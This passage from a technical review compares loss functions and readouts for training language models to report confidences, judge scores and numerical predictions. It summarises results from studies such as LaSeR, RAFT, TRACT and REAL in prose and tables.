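which is too high unless $\eta = 1$. A decision between two options that is right half the time should have a confidence of 0.5, and this loss trains it toward 0.75. On the moderation questions, which have two options, the models were right about 89% of the time, so a perfectly trained model would be overconfident by between 0.05 and 0.06 on average. The measured ECEs were between 0.07 and 0.09, so most of the remaining error may come from the target. CREDO avoids this conflict because its two tokens are separate from the answer, and lowering the confidence cannot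 change the decision.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, also use a reserved token, but the model never has to write it. After the response ends, they read the probability $p$ of one unused special token and turn it into a score:

$$r_s = 0.1\,(\ln p + 23)$$

The constant 23 comes from the token's probability before training, which is usually about $e^{-23}$. A squared loss trains the score toward 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 1 requires only $p = e^{-13}$, or about two in a million, so the loss barely changes the model's other predictions. Yang and colleagues warn that cross-entropy would push the token's probability toward 1 after a correct solution and could interfere with training the reasoning.

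CREDO trained three models on mathematics and measured how well the score separates right from wrong solutions, using the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, this mean was 0.80, compared with 0.49 when a GRPO model judged its own solutions in a separate prompt. A reward model with 72 billion parameters also reached 0.80 on the same solutions. Average accuracy on the problems rose from 41.8% to 42.7% when the score also contributed to the advantage, but was 41.1% when the score did not.

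The score is not a calibrated probability, although a squared loss would normally make it one. Yang and colleagues weight the loss so that correct and wrong solutions count equally in each batch. If 80% of the solutions in a batch are correct, each wrong solution has four times the weight of a correct one, and the score that minimizes the loss for a solution with an 80% chance of being correct is 0.5. This weighting suits labeling solutions as right or wrong at a threshold of 0.5, but the score would need a correction before it could be read as a confidence. The score also worked less well beyond mathematics: when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general reasoning, the same measure stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 during training, and feeding the score back into the advantage made the model worse.

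## The same choice when a language model outputs a score

Language models also output numbers other than confidences, such as essay grades, ratings of other models' answers and predictions of a program's memory use. As with confidence, training can score either the written number or the model's distribution over possible numbers. Several studies of these models change little except the loss or how the number is read from that distribution.

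### Training the expected score

*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) proposed choosing the reported value to suit the error measure, which for squared error means reporting the expected value. Suppose readers would give a product one star with probability 0.51 and five stars with probability 0.49, and a model swaps the two probabilities. The true average is 2.96 stars. The model's expected value is 3.04, but greedy decoding gives 5. Lukasik and colleagues use a similar case to prove that greedy decoding can be far off even when the model's distribution is almost right.

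Their own method, regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), trains the expected value. Its loss is the score of the mean, with the correct rating in place of the outcome. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, with 10,000 training examples per product category, and to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. The table gives the root mean squared error for the 9-billion-parameter model. The separate head predicts a number from the logit of one special token and also trains with squared error.

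| Test set | Cross-entropy, written number | Cross-entropy, expected value | Separate head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless products | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Personal care | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Music | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

On three of the four sets, changing the readout reduced the error more than changing the loss did afterwards. With the 2-billion-parameter model, changing the loss reduced the error more on all four. The separate head came within 0.04 of RAFT on every set with both models, so most of the gain over cross-entropy doesn't depend on using number tokens. In CREDO's comparison, a separate head also did nearly as well as the trained readout in mathematics.

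The tokens hardly need to be numerals. When the letters "a" to "e" stood for the five ratings of wireless products, the error rose by only 0.01. Using only the digits 1 and 9 gave an error within 0.02 of that for the full set, because a weighted average of the two can express any value in between. This supports the two-token readout for confidence, as long as the user has access to the token probabilities.

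Lukasik and colleagues also tried a readout with the tokens "0" and "1" on sentence similarity, with ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. Squared loss and log loss gave the same error with a small PaLM 2 model (0.63) and nearly the same error with a larger one (0.54 and 0.53). Log loss has much larger gradients when a model starts out confidently wrong, but that made little difference to the final error here.

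With more data, cross-entropy may catch up. *Decoding-Based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) found that models trained with cross-entropy to write numbers digit by digit performed as well as standard regression heads. *RELISH* (2026) notes that large-scale training with cross-entropy can match or exceed methods that predict a number directly.

### The score of the mean against the expected-score loss

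In an appendix, Lukasik and colleagues compare RAFT with the expected-score loss, a comparison that none of the confidence studies made directly. On sentence similarity with the 9-billion-parameter model, the error was 0.98 with the expected-score loss and 0.40 with RAFT.

They point out that the expected-score loss leads the model to a single level, so the model has to round. But rounding can't explain most of this gap. If the ratings are spread evenly, rounding to whole numbers adds 1/12 to the squared error, which would only raise 0.40 to about 0.49.

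The digit probabilities may be part of the explanation, because RAFT doesn't rescale them to sum to one by default. This doesn't harm RAFT, because its squared error corrects a total that is too low. But if the other run also left them unscaled, the model could have lowered its loss by moving probability to tokens that are not digits. ConfTuner's renormalization prevents this. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since RAFT's error in the main results is 0.51 on the same data and model. I wouldn't expect a gap like this between two well-implemented confidence losses.

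After RAFT training, the probabilities were on average more spread out over the digits than before. Lukasik and colleagues think this is good because the model keeps its uncertainty. Some spread is unavoidable, though, since a model that predicts 3.4 with whole-number tokens must put probability on at least two of them.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, extended RAFT to judges, models that write an analysis of a response and then score it from 1 to 5. The loss adds cross-entropy on the analysis to the squared error of the expected score. The first stage of training uses analyses written by GPT-4. The resulting model then writes its own analyses of the training examples, and the second stage trains a fresh copy of the base model on these analyses and the original correct scores.

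They trained Mistral 7B on about 100,000 examples. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with the correct scores on four benchmarks.

| Analyses in training | Loss on the score | Readout | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Written score | 0.488 |
| None | RAFT | Expected score | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Written score | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | RAFT with cross-entropy | Expected score | 0.556 |
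| The model's own | Cross-entropy | Written score | 0.521 |
| The model's own | Cross-entropy | Expected score | 0.617 |
| The model's own | RAFT with cross-entropy | Expected score | 0.650 |

The last three rows separate the effect of the readout from that of the loss. With the same training text, using the expected score raised the correlation by 0.096, and using the regression loss raised it by a further 0.033. Correlation doesn't change if a judge adds half a point to every score, so these gains are more like a gain in AUROC than a gain in calibration.

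The new loss and readout together brought no improvement when the training text included GPT-4's analyses. The first-stage model's error on its training examples was 0.12 when it was given GPT-4's analysis and 0.63 when it was given its own. After the second stage, both errors were 0.45. The first-stage model had learned to score GPT-4's analyses, but in use it would be given only its own. A confidence loss could fail in the same way if it were applied after reasoning that another model had written.

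### Reading an untrained judge's distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, changed only how the score is read from the model's output distribution. They gave four language model judges pairs of responses for which human preferences were known. The expected score, which is the mean of the distribution over scores, identified the preferred response more accurately than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

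The next table shows results on the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench for judges that score each response separately, on a scale of 1 to 9, without writing an explanation. A tie counts as half correct. The Brier score treats each comparison as a probability that one response is better.

| Readout | GPT-4o: accuracy | Brier | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score | 84.0% | 0.118 | 72.2% | 0.192 |
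| Median | 84.6% | 0.112 | 73.6% | 0.191 |
| Expected score, rounded | 85.2% | 0.109 | 75.0% | 0.186 |
| Expected score | 88.0% | 0.102 | 79.3% | 0.155 |
| Expected score minus a penalty for downward spread | 88.4% | 0.100 | 79.9% | 0.152 |

Ties account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the most probable score and the expected score. Llama's most probable scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and the expected score was right on 69% of those. Breaking the ties this way adds $0.35 \times (69 - 50) \approx 6.7$ points, out of a total gain of 7.1. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 points out of a total gain of 4.0.

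On a finer scale of 1 to 99, the accuracy of GPT-4o's most probable score fell to 81.7% and ties became slightly more common. The accuracy of its rounded expected score rose to 86.5%, since that score could use the additional levels. When Dai and Wang offered 101 confidence levels, the reported values likewise stayed on a few round numbers.

Penalizing downward spread improved accuracy by about half a point. An equivalent readout for confidence would lower the reported value when the distribution has a tail toward low levels. This would need its own test, because subtracting anything from a calibrated expected confidence makes it too low.

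### How reasoning narrows the distribution

When the judges wrote a brief explanation first, their distributions narrowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. Llama's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% with the expected score, but only from 72.2% to 69.6% with the most probable score. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by about a percentage point in either direction.

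When judges gave scores, the expected score was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. But smaller judges that had to name the better response directly usually needed the explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt for explanations in each setting.

Part of a judge's uncertainty is about which explanation it will write. Once it has written one that identifies a serious flaw, a low score is almost certain. The distribution over scores at that point doesn't account for the other explanations it might have written. Averaging over several explanations can recover some of this uncertainty, but it takes more computation.

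Reasoning was less of a problem for trained judges. In Chiang and colleagues' experiments, the full method with reasoning scored 0.650, compared with 0.623 for RAFT without reasoning. Damani and colleagues also found that a written analysis improved RLCR's calibration. So narrowing the distribution doesn't necessarily make a trained confidence worse, but it leaves less room for the expected confidence to improve on the written number.

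### Rewarding the written score or the expected score

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison close to the one missing from the confidence literature. They applied reinforcement learning to a Mistral 7B judge already trained with Chiang and colleagues' method. One run rewarded the judge for matching the correct score exactly, another used the squared error of its most probable score, and a third, REAL, used its full distribution over scores.

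| Reward | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.632 |
| 1 for the exact score, 0 otherwise | 0.641 |
| Squared error of the most probable score | 0.634 |
| Squared error of the expected score | 0.660 |
| The same plus the log probability of the correct score (REAL) | 0.679 |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, and the expected score does better by 0.026. The full method's gain came entirely from benchmarks unlike the training data. On the benchmark most similar to that data, REAL reached 0.932 and the exact-score reward reached 0.937. On the other three, REAL was ahead by 0.044 to 0.064.

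Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the starting model already gives the right score after many of its analyses, and a reward on the written score treats all of these analyses alike. Confidence training has the same problem when the model writes a confidence of 0.9 in every response in a group.

However, their squared-error baseline uses the most probable score, whereas RLCR samples its confidence. An analysis that gives a score of 5 a probability of 0.9 would produce a sampled 5 more often than one that gives it 0.8, so it would get a higher reward on average. Sampling therefore keeps information that greedy decoding discards, but adds noise. The evaluation also favours REAL, because it uses expected scores, which only REAL trained.

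### Where rewards on decoded numbers win

In early 2025, Song and Bahri left open how reinforcement learning would affect numerical prediction. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* tested this on 100 tabular prediction tasks, using small networks that wrote each number as eight binary digits. The networks were first trained with cross-entropy, then trained further with either a token-level loss or reinforcement learning, where the reward was the negative squared error of the complete number. Each prediction was the mean of 128 samples.

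| Further training | Root mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.767 |
| Number token loss, averaged version | 0.531 | 0.769 |
| Number token loss, squared version | 0.532 | 0.769 |
| Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| Reinforcement learning, ReMax | 0.515 | 0.773 |

ReMax, which uses the reward of the greedy output as its baseline, also performed best at predicting the memory use of programs, raising the rank correlation from 0.935 to 0.967. Further training with token-level losses lowered the correlation to between 0.867 and 0.913.

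A reward on the complete number has an advantage when the number takes several tokens. An error in the first of eight binary digits shifts the prediction by half the range, while an error in the last shifts it by less than half a percent. A loss that treats each digit separately doesn't account for this difference, but a reward on the complete number does. The result is therefore relevant to confidences written in several tokens, such as 0.85. It isn't evidence against ConfTuner's loss, which already scores complete values because each confidence level is one token.

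GRPO had a higher error than ReMax mostly because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With decimal digits, GRPO's error was 0.563, and removing the division lowered it to 0.548, close to ReMax's 0.546. Confidence training often uses GRPO, so the same change would be worth testing there.

Reinforcement learning also cut the average entropy of the output distribution by more than half. The best single sample became more accurate, but with many samples the original model was more likely to produce one close to the truth. The researchers warn that such sharpening harms calibration. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) proposes a reward that evaluates several predictions for the same input together. In principle, such a reward can favour a suitable spread, which a separate squared error for each prediction can't do.

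Losing the spread matters less when the output is a confidence. If a model predicts that a program will need 200 megabytes, only the spread around 200 shows how uncertain the prediction is. A confidence of 0.7 already expresses uncertainty about the answer, even if the model puts all the probability on 0.7.

### A known score and an unseen probability

For confidence, too, the squared loss is minimized by predicting the average target, which here is the probability of being correct. Breaking ties with the expected value should also help, and this benefit appeared in experiments on untrained confidence, though the gains from greedy readouts were smaller.

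The sizes of the training effects are less likely to carry over, because a yes-or-no outcome is a much noisier target. RAFT's error of 0.45 on a five-star scale is about 11% of the range, so the noise in the ratings has a variance of at most about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single outcome with a 70% chance of success has a variance of 0.21, about 17 times as much. An exact gradient removes the noise from sampling the number but not the noise in the target, so it probably helps a judge more than a model that learns confidence from single outcomes.

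Learning confidence with cross-entropy is also harder than learning a judge's scores. A judge's training data contain examples of every score, whereas a model trained on outcomes learns to write only 0 or 1. Comparisons with cross-entropy on judges therefore apply better to confidence training with fractional targets, such as CalibSFT's, than to training on outcomes.

Finally, an essay's correct grade stays the same while the judge trains, but a model's chance of being right changes whenever training changes its answers. A confidence that was accurate at the start of a run may therefore be too low by the end.
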